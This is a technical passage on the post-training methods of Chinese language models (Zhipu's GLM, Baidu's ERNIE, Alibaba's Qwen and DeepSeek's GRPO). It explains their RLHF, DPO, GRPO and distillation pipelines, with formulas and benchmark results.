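$$r(x,y)=\big[r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

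Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model $\pi_0$. If the reference answers in the example have typical scores, the poem's reward is now 0 and the solution's is 1. The subtraction removes a source of noise without changing which answers are best, because the reference score is the same for every answer to a prompt. Hou and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar idea, and DeepSeek's GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers for much the same purpose.

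The evidence for this step is mixed. In a comparison of two training runs, rewards rose at a similar pace with and without the reference answer. With it, rewards began near zero and the loss was steadier. But according to the paper's text, the run without it strayed less from the SFT model, which would count against the method unless that statement is an error.

The team also found that RLHF made the model lose some of what it had learned during SFT. When a user asked who it was, the model called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM, and it sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other programs read. OpenAI had limited similar losses by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. Zhipu mixed in a small number of human-written examples for the affected tasks.

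Zhipu also modified DPO, the less resource-intensive alternative. Hou and colleagues kept their reward model, which DPO does not need, and used it to choose pairs from the language model's own answers, so they could produce new pairs without asking annotators for each one.

### A Chinese test with an American judge

To measure the gain, the team needed a test of open-ended answers in Chinese. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) had built one, *AlignBench*, also mostly at Tsinghua and Zhipu, so Zhipu's models were later tested on a benchmark that its own researchers had helped create. The developers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Baichuan and MiniMax's Abab models adopted it too.

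AlignBench contains 683 questions in eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 receives the model's answer, a reference answer and a set of criteria, writes an analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. None of the eight categories covers safety or political content, so a model can do well on AlignBench and still fail the tests for filing.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Overall | Writing | Mathematics | Logic | Average length of answer (tokens) |
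|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.37 | 7.45 | 5.87 | 5.42 | 306 |
| SFT and DPO | 6.68 | 7.97 | 6.12 | 5.60 | 411 |
| SFT and PPO | 6.75 | 7.92 | 5.85 | 6.02 | 380 |

The published overall scores match a calculation in which mathematics and logic together count for half and the other six categories for the other half, rather than a plain average of all eight. PPO's gain of 0.38 came from logic and from language tasks such as writing, while mathematics did not improve.

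GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and PPO and DPO both made the large model's answers longer. Hou and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain in creative writing. PPO made the small model's answers slightly shorter, from 255 tokens to 237, but still raised its overall score from 4.58 to 4.90, so length cannot explain that gain. DPO lengthened the small model's answers to 428 tokens and raised its score less.

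A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In the same results, GPT-4 gave its own answers 7.53 and those of Zhipu's GLM-4 7.75, so it did not always rank itself first, but it could still have scored its own answers too generously. A more practical weakness is that the scores depend on one company's product. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a Chinese preference dataset, used GPT-4o as the judge to save resources and had to rerun the other models to compare them. AlignBench scores from different years may therefore come from different judges.

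English tests are no substitute for Chinese ones such as AlignBench. *YuLan* (2024), a report on another Chinese model, compares several models on AlignBench and on an English test that also uses GPT-4 as the judge, and the models' results in the two languages were quite different.

Zhipu also had human annotators compare answers from the SFT and PPO versions to 400 Chinese instructions, with two annotators for each. PPO won 30 percent of comparisons and SFT won 15 percent, and the rest were ties. This gap of 15 percentage points is the "15% more wins" in the paper's abstract. Excluding ties, annotators chose the PPO version in two-thirds of comparisons.

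The gain was very uneven. Training on preferences taught the model to write answers that people liked but hardly helped it calculate. In creative writing, PPO won 40 percent of comparisons and lost 8 percent. In mathematics, it won 16 percent and lost 14 percent, a difference of one question out of the 50 in each category.

### A critic for mathematics

Zhipu tried to fill this gap with *ChatGLM-Math* (2024), released the same month. An ordinary reward model scores a confident solution on its style, so the team trained a separate critic, Math-Critique, from the language model. The critic takes a question, a reference answer and an attempted solution, and produces a comment and a score. Unlike a verifiable reward, it can mark down a solution to 17 times 24 that reaches the correct answer, 408, through a faulty step.

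The procedure, which the team calls Self-Critique, then has two stages. In the first, the model writes several solutions to each question and trains on those the critic rates highly. In the second, it trains with DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions to the same question. The first stage is a form of rejection sampling, which Meta had used for Llama 2, and researchers at Stanford University developed DPO. Zhipu's contribution was to use one model to both write and critique the solutions, without a stronger outside model or manual labelling.

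A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way led open models on several mathematics tests and beat GPT-4 on MathUserEval, a test the same team devised. The method's weakness is that the critic comes from the model it judges, so the two may share errors. If both apply the same false rule of algebra, training will reinforce it. The reference answer limits this risk only when the mistake changes the result.

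### Baidu's X1 and ERNIE 4.5

Baidu announced X1, its first reasoning model, on 16 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1. It described the training much as it had in 2023, with a list: reinforcement learning in progressive steps, chains of thought that include tool use, and a unified reward system. Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 on the same day but gave a fuller account of that model's training only at the end of June, when it published the weights of the series.

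The release consisted of ten models with 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). The larger ones are mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so at most 47 billion parameters are active at a time.

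Post-training for the text models began with SFT on examples with and without long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning followed in three stages. The first used logic puzzles and the second used mathematics and programming, all tasks with clear right answers. The third mixed in general requests. Rewards depended on the task. Programs ran code and checked results, another model compared answers with a reference where exact matching would be too strict, and checklists and reward models scored responses to open-ended requests.

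Baidu also used a less familiar method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), which the model card for *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT* calls a modified reinforcement learning method. UPO adds a DPO-like loss, computed on pairs of better and worse answers, to the PPO objective. PPO learns from the size of a score, while DPO learns from which of two answers is better. If a reward model begins to score every answer to a prompt too generously, its comparison of two answers may still be sound, so the DPO-like loss can steady the PPO signal. Both PPO and DPO came from published American work, and Baidu combined them in one round of training.

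Outsiders can repeat only some of this. Baidu lists SFT and DPO, but not UPO, among the methods for its released software, *ERNIEKit*. A later version of ERNIE 4.5 reasons about images, and its training data and reward models are undisclosed, according to *Ernie 5 is huge and natively generates multiple media*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

### ERNIE 5 and the trouble with very large models

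Baidu's ERNIE Team published the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* in February 2026. ERNIE 5.0 handles text, images, audio and video and has over a trillion parameters, of which fewer than 3 percent are active for any token. It went through the same pipeline as ERNIE 4.5, and the new material in the report covers problems with reinforcement learning at this size.

Writing answers takes more than 90 percent of training time, and one problem was that a single very long chain of thought can hold up a whole batch and leave machines idle. An existing method, APRIL, starts more answers than it needs, trains on those that finish first and completes the rest later. However, short answers usually belong to easy questions, so the difficulty of the training data swings back and forth. Baidu instead fixed in advance which questions belong to each batch. While the longest answer is still being written, idle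 machines start on questions for later batches. Every question stays in its assigned batch, although an older version of the model may have written the beginning of some answers.

Another problem was a loss of variety. Early in training the model could become nearly certain of every next token and stop trying alternatives. One cause lies in the software. Developers generally use one program to write answers quickly and another to train the model, and small numerical differences mean that the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In an MoE model a tiny difference can send the token to different experts, which makes the mismatch worse. IcePop, a method from Ant Group, divides one program's probability by the other's,

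$$k=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y_j)},$$

and ignores the token $y_j$ when $k$ falls outside a set range.

Baidu combined IcePop with GSPO, an Alibaba algorithm that measures how far the model has changed over a whole answer instead of token by token. When Baidu applied IcePop's test to whole answers too, the test threw out many of the answers the model was most certain of, and the variety of the model's answers quickly collapsed. Baidu fixed this by keeping GSPO's whole-answer measure but applying the test to single tokens. If 3 tokens in an answer of 1,000 fail the test, training skips those 3 and learns from the other 997.

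The other cause was easy questions, because training kept reinforcing answers the model could already produce. When the model's success rate on a question passes a threshold and it generates a correct answer with little uncertainty, Baidu reduces or removes that answer's effect on training.

Very hard questions cause the opposite trouble. If every attempt fails, all attempts earn zero and the model learns nothing about which was better. Baidu therefore added the beginning of a worked chain of thought to such questions, for example the opening lines of a solution to a competition problem about a 24-sided polygon. The share of the solution that the model sees shrinks over time:

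$$p_{\mathrm{hint}}=p_{\mathrm{initial}}\cdot\exp(-\gamma\, t\cdot \mathrm{pass}_{\mathrm{initial}}).$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $\gamma$ sets how fast the hint shrinks, and $\mathrm{pass}_{\mathrm{initial}}$ is the SFT model's success rate on the question when it has several tries. Suppose the hint starts at half the solution and $\gamma$ is 0.01. After 300 steps, the hint is about 5 percent of the solution for a question with an initial rate of 0.8, and 37 percent for one with a rate of 0.1. For a question that the SFT model never solved, the exponent is zero, so under this formula the hint never shrinks. On these hardest questions, the schedule alone would not produce the gradual move to unaided work that the report describes.

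Baidu shows how its token-level test affected the course of training, but not how much each technique added to the finished model's scores. It also leaves out the thresholds another team would need to repeat the work.

Post-training as a whole had a large effect. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the base model scored 57 percent and the finished model 86. On a test of programming problems, the score rose from 32 percent to 76. The comparison is not exact because Baidu gave the base model worked examples in its prompt. On short factual questions in Chinese, the score fell from 90 to 86, which fits the idea that post-training draws out what a model already knows and adds few facts.

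ERNIE 5.0 compared best with its early 2026 rivals at following instructions. Baidu measured its score at 66 percent on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, ahead of 62.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ERNIE was weaker in competition mathematics, scoring 89 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, against 93 percent for DeepSeek's V3.2.

### Specialists and their merger

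Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 in reasoning, agent tasks and instruction following in one sequence. In an agent task, the model uses tools over many steps, for instance to search the web or to edit and run code. For GLM-4.5, an open-weight model released earlier, in July 2025, Zhipu instead trained separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, then distilled all three into one model. These experts are complete models, unlike the sub-networks in an MoE.

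Baidu adopted a similar design for ERNIE 5.1, which it released on 9 May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6%* (2026). It did so to avoid what it calls the seesaw effect, in which coding, logic and creativity weaken one another when a single model trains on everything together. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* describes four stages. Baidu starts with joint SFT, then trains experts for code, reasoning and agent tasks in parallel, each with its own rewards. A student model then learns from all the experts, and a final round of reinforcement learning covers open conversation.

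The third stage uses on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation a student imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it never learns how to recover from its own mistakes. Here the student writes the answer and the teacher shows, at every token, which continuations it would have favoured. The student then reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)},$$

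where the sum runs over possible next tokens $v$, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that, at one digit of a sum, the student gives 80 percent to the wrong digit and 20 to the right one, while the teacher gives 5 and 95. The penalty is about 1.9, and it falls to zero when the two agree. A check on the final answer gives one signal for the whole solution, whereas this gives one for every token.

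The model card of *MiniCPM5 1B*, a small model from another Chinese developer, credits the method to Thinking Machines Lab, a company in San Francisco. It also describes a shortcut, in which the developer compares only the tokens to which the student or the teacher assigns the highest probabilities.

Distillation suits tasks with a narrow range of good answers. A story can continue in many ways, and a student model that copies its teachers too closely becomes predictable. Baidu therefore ends post-training with reinforcement learning on conversation and creative writing, according to i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models*.

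Zhipu revised its training design for GLM-5 in February 2026. It trains the model on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests, and uses distillation from the earlier stages to keep later ones from erasing what the model has learned. Hou and colleagues had encountered this kind of forgetting in 2024, but the problem is harder now because a model has to retain whole skills, not just its name.

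Agent tasks also changed how Zhipu ran its training. For a programming task, Zhipu can take a real bug from a public project, let the model search the files and edit the code, and base the reward on whether the project's tests pass. Because one attempt may take seconds and another many minutes, Zhipu used its open-source framework, slime, to let some machines generate attempts while others updated the model.

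In Zhipu's tests, *GLM-5* (2026) clearly improved on its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and led open models overall, though it was only about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in reasoning. Zhipu built another test, CC-Bench-V2, to measure performance on longer programming tasks in website design, server software and multi-step projects. Unlike AlignBench, which other developers adopted, CC-Bench-V2 is internal.

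## Alibaba's Qwen: from Qwen-Chat to QwQ

Alibaba's Qwen team has described its post-training in a series of technical reports, which show how its methods changed from version to version. In 2023 the team followed OpenAI's sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO. By 2025 it was using older Qwen models to write and grade much of the training data, and programs to check the answers to mathematics and coding problems. The scores in the reports come from the company's own evaluations, except for some rivals' scores, which it took from the rivals' official results or from public leaderboards.

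### Qwen-Chat in 2023

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the first chat models, which Alibaba released with open weights in sizes of 7 and 14 billion parameters. For SFT, annotators produced natural conversations, and the team left out data that followed fixed question templates. It stored each conversation in a format modelled on OpenAI's ChatML, which marks every stretch of text as system instructions, a user's message or the assistant's reply. The model learned to predict only the replies, so it didn't practise writing users' questions. The report doesn't give the number of examples, but training ran for 4,000 steps with 128 sequences each, or about half a million sequences, counting repeats.

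The team trained the reward model in two rounds, first on a very large set of comparisons and then on better-labelled ones. For the second round, they sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled evenly across them to cover many kinds of request. This round made the reward model better at predicting the preferences of Alibaba's annotators, but not those of people in general. Its accuracy rose from 63 to 75 percent on one of Qwen's own preference tests, but fell from 77 to 74 percent on a similar test from Anthropic, an American AI company.

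The team then ran PPO, generating two answers to each prompt. For the first 50 steps it trained only the value network, so that this network could adapt to the reward model before the language model was updated. Like OpenAI, the team mixed in pretraining text to preserve the model's existing abilities. It found that giving this text too much weight hindered the preference training.

To test the result, three annotators ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions. The RLHF version of the 14-billion-parameter model clearly beat the SFT versions but did worse than GPT-4. Bai and colleagues thought the test was too small to measure the gap with OpenAI's models accurately.

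Qwen looks better in another in-house test, in which models had to choose a software tool for a task. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen picked the right one 98 percent of the time and GPT-4 95 percent. However, Qwen's SFT data included about 2,000 examples of tool use and similar tasks, some in the same prompt format as the test. GPT-4 may have lost a few points because the format was unfamiliar.

### Instructions written by models and checked by programs

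In 2024 Alibaba replaced PPO with DPO and aimed to minimise human labelling. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) describes an SFT dataset of more than 500,000 examples, much of it produced automatically.

The team began with a large collection of existing instructions, used a tagging model to label them by subject and intention, and selected a varied set. A Qwen model then made the instructions harder by adding requirements. For example, "Describe this kettle" might become "Describe this kettle in under 80 words without using the word 'hot'". Several Qwen models answered each instruction, and annotators ranked the answers. The best answer could serve as an SFT example, and the ranking supplied pairs for DPO.

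For tasks that a program can check, the team dispensed with the annotators:

- In mathematics it used rejection sampling. The model writes several solutions, and the team keeps those that reach the correct answer by steps the model judges reasonable. If three attempts at 17 times 24 end in 408 and one ends in 398, the three can become SFT examples, and the fourth can be the rejected answer in a DPO pair.
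- In programming the model writes both a solution and test cases, and a computer runs one against the other.
- For instructions with explicit requirements, the model writes a short Python function that checks them, such as one that counts the words in the description of the kettle.

With the last two methods, a model that misunderstands a task may write both a wrong solution and a test that accepts it. For the next generation, Qwen2.5, the team also had models write unit tests for the checking code, which should catch some faulty checks.

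Creative writing has no such test, and few annotators write well enough to supply the examples. So the team took literary works in the public domain and had a model write instructions that each work could be a response to. For safety and values, the team gave models a set of written principles and asked for answers that followed them and answers that broke them.

Preference training then had two rounds, starting with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the second round, the model generated several new answers, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair, much as Zhipu had done.

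The second round used an unusual optimizer, the software that turns each training signal into a change of weights, to reduce the alignment tax. This is the loss of existing abilities that OpenAI and Zhipu had also seen in RLHF. One remedy is to merge the weights of the models from before and after training, which gives up some of the new behavior to recover some of the old ability. Developers usually merge once, at the end. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) describes the optimizer, which merges during training instead. The paper reports tests with DPO on a model from Meta and on chat models from Qwen1.5, the series between Qwen and Qwen2.

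Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 "greatly falls behind" Meta's similar-sized Llama 3 at following instructions. They planned to fix this with better post-training data.

### Qwen2.5 and the division of labor between DPO and GRPO

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an SFT dataset of over a million examples, twice the previous size. Several automatic judges scored the answers, and the team kept only those that every judge rated flawless. Some of the new data trained the model to write responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, instead of the usual 2,000 or less. To create this data, the team took long texts from the pretraining data and had a model write a request that each text might answer.

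Qwen2.5 then used two kinds of training, each for a different kind of task. The first was DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, covering mathematics, programming, logic and following precise instructions, tasks on which reward models are unreliable. The SFT model answered new questions, and each pair used an answer that passed automatic checks as the preferred one and an answer that failed as the rejected one. People also reviewed the data.

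The second was GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm. The team generated eight answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. This training targeted qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The labelling criteria mention politics once, in a list of biases to avoid. The team trained first on prompts whose answers received widely varying scores, for the same reason that Zhipu had dropped prompts whose answers all scored the same.

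Qwen2.5 therefore had automatic checks and an algorithm, GRPO, that learns from answers the model generates during training, but the report describes their use in separate stages. The checks only sorted answers into fixed pairs, and GRPO relied on scores from a reward model. Reasoning models such as QwQ combined automatic checks with learning from newly generated answers.

The reports allow a comparison of three generations at the same size, 72 billion parameters:

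| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH), base model | MATH, post-trained | Instruction following (IFEval), post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 34.1 | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 51.1 | 69.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.1 | 83.1 | 84.1 |

The MATH score rises from the base model to the post-trained model by 8 points in the first generation, 18 in the second and 21 in the third. This suggests post-training became more effective, but the comparison can mislead. The base models had four worked examples in their prompts, and for the larger Qwen1.5-110B, the score drops from 49.6 to 42.0 after post-training.

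The base models are also an imperfect baseline for measuring what post-training changed. Alibaba has mixed instructions and answers into pretraining data since the first Qwen, and for Qwen2.5 it used the post-trained Qwen2-72B to generate some of the pretraining text. Behaviors from one generation's post-training, perhaps including steered answers, can therefore carry over into the next generation's base model.

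The models may also have seen the test questions during training. The Qwen2.5 team removed any training text that shared at least 13 tokens, in the same order, with a test question if those tokens made up at least 60 percent of the shorter of the two. This filter catches copies but not thorough paraphrases, and outside researchers have since questioned whether some results obtained with Qwen models reflect reasoning or memory.

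### QwQ and reinforcement learning on checked answers

Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, its first open reasoning model, in November 2024, and the finished QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025. Both build on Qwen2.5. Much less is known about their training than about Qwen2.5's, because Alibaba announced them in blog posts instead of full technical reports. NVIDIA's listing of QwQ-32B gives the training data as "Unknown".

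The public outline of QwQ-32B's reinforcement learning has two stages. The first used only verifiable rewards, which came from checking mathematics answers and running tests on code. A shorter second stage covered general tasks and used a reward model and some rule-based checks. Alibaba Cloud lists better instruction following, closer agreement with human preferences and improved performance as an agent among the gains.

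The order helps in practice because the model can train longer against a check that is hard to exploit than against a reward model.

Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, quotes Alibaba's claim that QwQ-32B performs comparably to DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. QwQ needs far less memory than R1. It does nearly as much computation per token, however, because R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

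Alibaba's later measurements mostly support the claim in mathematics. QwQ scored 79.5 percent on the 2024 AIME and R1 scored 79.8. On the 2025 competition, they scored 69.5 and 70.0. QwQ trailed R1 by 65.6 to 71.5 on the science test GPQA Diamond, perhaps because a smaller model stores fewer facts.

Newer models have since scored higher. Within two months, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B beat QwQ on 17 of 23 tests, and in early 2026 Baidu measured DeepSeek's V3.2 at 93 percent on the 2025 AIME.

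### The four stages of Qwen3

Qwen3 combined QwQ's reasoning with the quick answers of an ordinary chatbot. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of post-training.

The first stage was SFT on long chains of thought, which the team calls a cold start. The team used Qwen2.5-72B to remove questions whose answers were hard to verify or that the model could answer without reasoning. It then used QwQ-32B to generate several solutions to each remaining question, and discarded those with wrong answers, repetition, guesswork or an inappropriate mix of languages. The team kept this stage small so that the model would learn the pattern of reasoning but could still find better methods by itself.

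The second stage was GRPO with verifiable rewards, on only 3,995 problems. The team chose problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent, a gain of four or five problems out of 30. Tülu 3 had gained much less from a larger set of prompts, but it started from weaker models and was tested on school arithmetic, where there was little room for improvement.

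The third stage used SFT again, on a mixture of answers with and without thinking, to teach the model to give both. The second-stage model generated the reasoning examples itself, so that training on them would not make it revert to an older model's behavior. Users can switch thinking on or off with a short flag in the message, and if a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the last. When thinking is off, the reply still includes the space for the chain of thought but leaves it empty, so a developer can force a direct answer by inserting the empty space in advance.

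As a side effect of this training, a developer can limit the length of the model's reasoning by cutting it off at a set point and inserting an instruction to answer now. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning, although the team never trained it to do so.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use and creative requests. Programs scored the answers when rules were enough to judge them. For other tasks, Qwen2.5-72B scored the answer by comparing it with a reference. If there was no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answer.

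The results for the largest Qwen3 model show where thinking helps:

| Test | With thinking | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Open-ended questions in Chinese (AlignBench, out of 10) | 8.94 | 8.91 |

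Thinking mode more than triples the mathematics score but barely changes scores for following instructions or answering open-ended Chinese questions. For many everyday requests, turning it off gives faster answers with little loss in quality.

### Small models and later releases

Alibaba trained its six smaller Qwen3 models to imitate answers from larger models, then used on-policy distillation, instead of putting them through all four stages. Baidu used on-policy distillation for ERNIE 5.1 a year later.

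The Qwen team reports that distillation gave better results than the four-stage process in a tenth of the computing time. The small models also solved more problems when allowed 64 attempts, which suggests that they had gained a wider range of working solutions as well as more reliable first answers. The figure for computing time comes from the company's preliminary experiments and appears to exclude the time spent training the large teacher models, which Alibaba needed anyway.

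With this method, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 65.6 percent on the 2025 AIME. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 49.6 percent. The models also differed in their pretraining and teachers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the distillation method alone.

Alibaba soon stopped combining thinking and non-thinking modes in every model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an updated version of the same small model, has no switch for thinking. Another successor, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, has a default prompt format that always turns thinking on. According to its model card, Alibaba's own GSPO algorithm made reinforcement learning more stable and efficient.

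Alibaba has also become slower to publish details. The Qwen3 report gives the number of reinforcement learning problems but, unlike the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 reports, not the size of its SFT datasets. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family in 2026, and in November *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, still listed the Qwen3.5 technical report as forthcoming. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max that month with closed weights.

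## DeepSeek before R1, and the origin of GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, comes from a paper on mathematics that DeepSeek published in February 2024, eleven months before it released R1. A month before that paper, DeepSeek had trained its first general chatbot with methods already standard elsewhere. By December it was training its flagship model, V3, using GRPO and data from a reasoning model it had not yet released.

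### From DPO to mathematics

DeepSeek LLM, released in January 2024, had 7-billion and 67-billion-parameter versions, both pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) reports that DeepSeek turned both into chatbots with SFT followed by DPO. DPO had been introduced less than a year earlier.

The larger chatbot scored 84.1 percent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but only 32.6 percent on the competition problems of MATH. DeepSeek's next project, DeepSeekMath, was a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The team took a model already trained on code, continued its pretraining for 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages, and then applied SFT on 776,000 examples in English and Chinese. After these two steps, the model scored 46.8 percent on MATH, well above the chatbot, which was almost ten times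 its size. The team devised GRPO for the final step, reinforcement learning.

### The network that GRPO removes

PPO uses a value network to estimate, at each token, how well the answer is likely to turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) gives two reasons for removing this network. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must make an estimate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer.

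Shao and colleagues report no measured memory saving, but it can be roughly estimated from the size of the value network that GRPO removes. At two bytes per parameter, a value network with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights alone, and several times that during training, because gradients and the optimizer's running averages also take up memory. A value network the size of V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.3 terabytes for its weights alone. GRPO still needs the model in training, a frozen reference copy and a source of rewards.

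GRPO replaces the value network's estimate with the average reward of several answers to the same question. This average is less subject to chance than the score of Zhipu's single reference answer. But the model must answer each question many times, so a given number of answers covers fewer questions.

### The objective

For each question $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

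$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Token $t$ of answer $y_i$ then contributes

$$g_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

to the objective. For each answer, GRPO adds up these contributions and divides the sum by $|y_i|$, the number of tokens in the answer. Training maximizes the expected average of the results over the $G$ answers. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability given by the older version that generated the answer. Training raises this ratio if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

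The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the older model gave a token in a good answer a probability of 30 percent, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 36 percent. The clip matters only when a developer makes several updates from the same answers. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 when they computed it and the clip had no effect in their experiment.

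The last term penalizes drift away from the reference model, which at first is the SFT model:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the token. The term is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is an estimate of the KL divergence used in RLHF. OpenAI's recipe subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO places it directly in the objective, which keeps it out of the calculation of advantages.

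### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 times 24?" eight times and gets 408 twice. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58.$$

Training makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely. The positive and negative values balance, since twice 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding. If a correct answer contains a muddled step, that step also gets +1.73.

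Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula as printed gives zero divided by zero. Developers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes every advantage zero. Only the drift penalty then affects training. Suppose the reference model gives a token 20 percent and the current model gives it 40 percent. With DeepSeek's setting of 0.04 for $\beta$, the penalty pushes the token's probability down with a weight of 0.02, far less than the 1.73 that a correct answer received above. A later variant of the algorithm, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025)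 uses, leaves such groups out of training.

### What DeepSeekMath tested

In DeepSeekMath, a reward model scored the answers during reinforcement learning, so the rewards were not simply 1 and 0. A program could check the final answers, but the team used such checks to produce training data for the reward model. The training used about 144,000 English questions, and the language model generated 64 answers to each.

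| Test | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic in English (GSM8K) | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| Competition mathematics in English (MATH) | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| School arithmetic in Chinese (MGSM-zh) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| Primary-school mathematics in Chinese (CMATH) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The Chinese scores rose about as much as the English ones, although the practice questions were all in English. The 4.9-point gain on MATH was much smaller than the lead that pretraining and SFT had already given DeepSeekMath over the general chatbot.

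Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, write that GRPO can achieve performance comparable to PPO's at lower cost. The original experiments do not establish this, because Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection sampling and not with PPO. They used a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and found three differences:

- Rejection sampling worked better when the current model wrote the answers than when they all came from the original SFT model. The gap opened late in training, once the two models had grown apart.
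- GRPO beat both versions of rejection sampling. In the example above, rejection sampling would train on the two correct answers and ignore the six wrong ones, while GRPO also learns from the failures. GRPO used graded scores as well, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.
- Scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the whole. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it, so a muddled step can lower the advantage of a solution that reaches the right number.

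The team also tried two rounds of training on the 7-billion-parameter model. Between rounds, it retrained the reward model on the language model's latest answers, mixed with 10 percent of older data, and made the improved language model the new reference model. Most of the benefit came in the first round.

The team also tested what the model had learned by drawing several answers to each question and checking whether the most common answer was right and whether at least one was right. Reinforcement learning improved the first measure but not the second. For example, if three of eight attempts at a sum give the correct answer, 408, and four give 398, the majority is wrong. If training raises the number of correct attempts to six, the majority becomes right, but the model could already find 408. Shao and colleagues concluded that the gain seemed to come from making correct answers more likely,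 not from new abilities. They suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from SFT and sampled answers in a simple way.

### DeepSeek-V2 and the cost of alignment

DeepSeek soon applied GRPO to a general assistant. DeepSeek-V2, released in mid-2024, is a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. Mohanty describes its post-training as SFT on 1.5 million examples followed by reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that the algorithm was GRPO.

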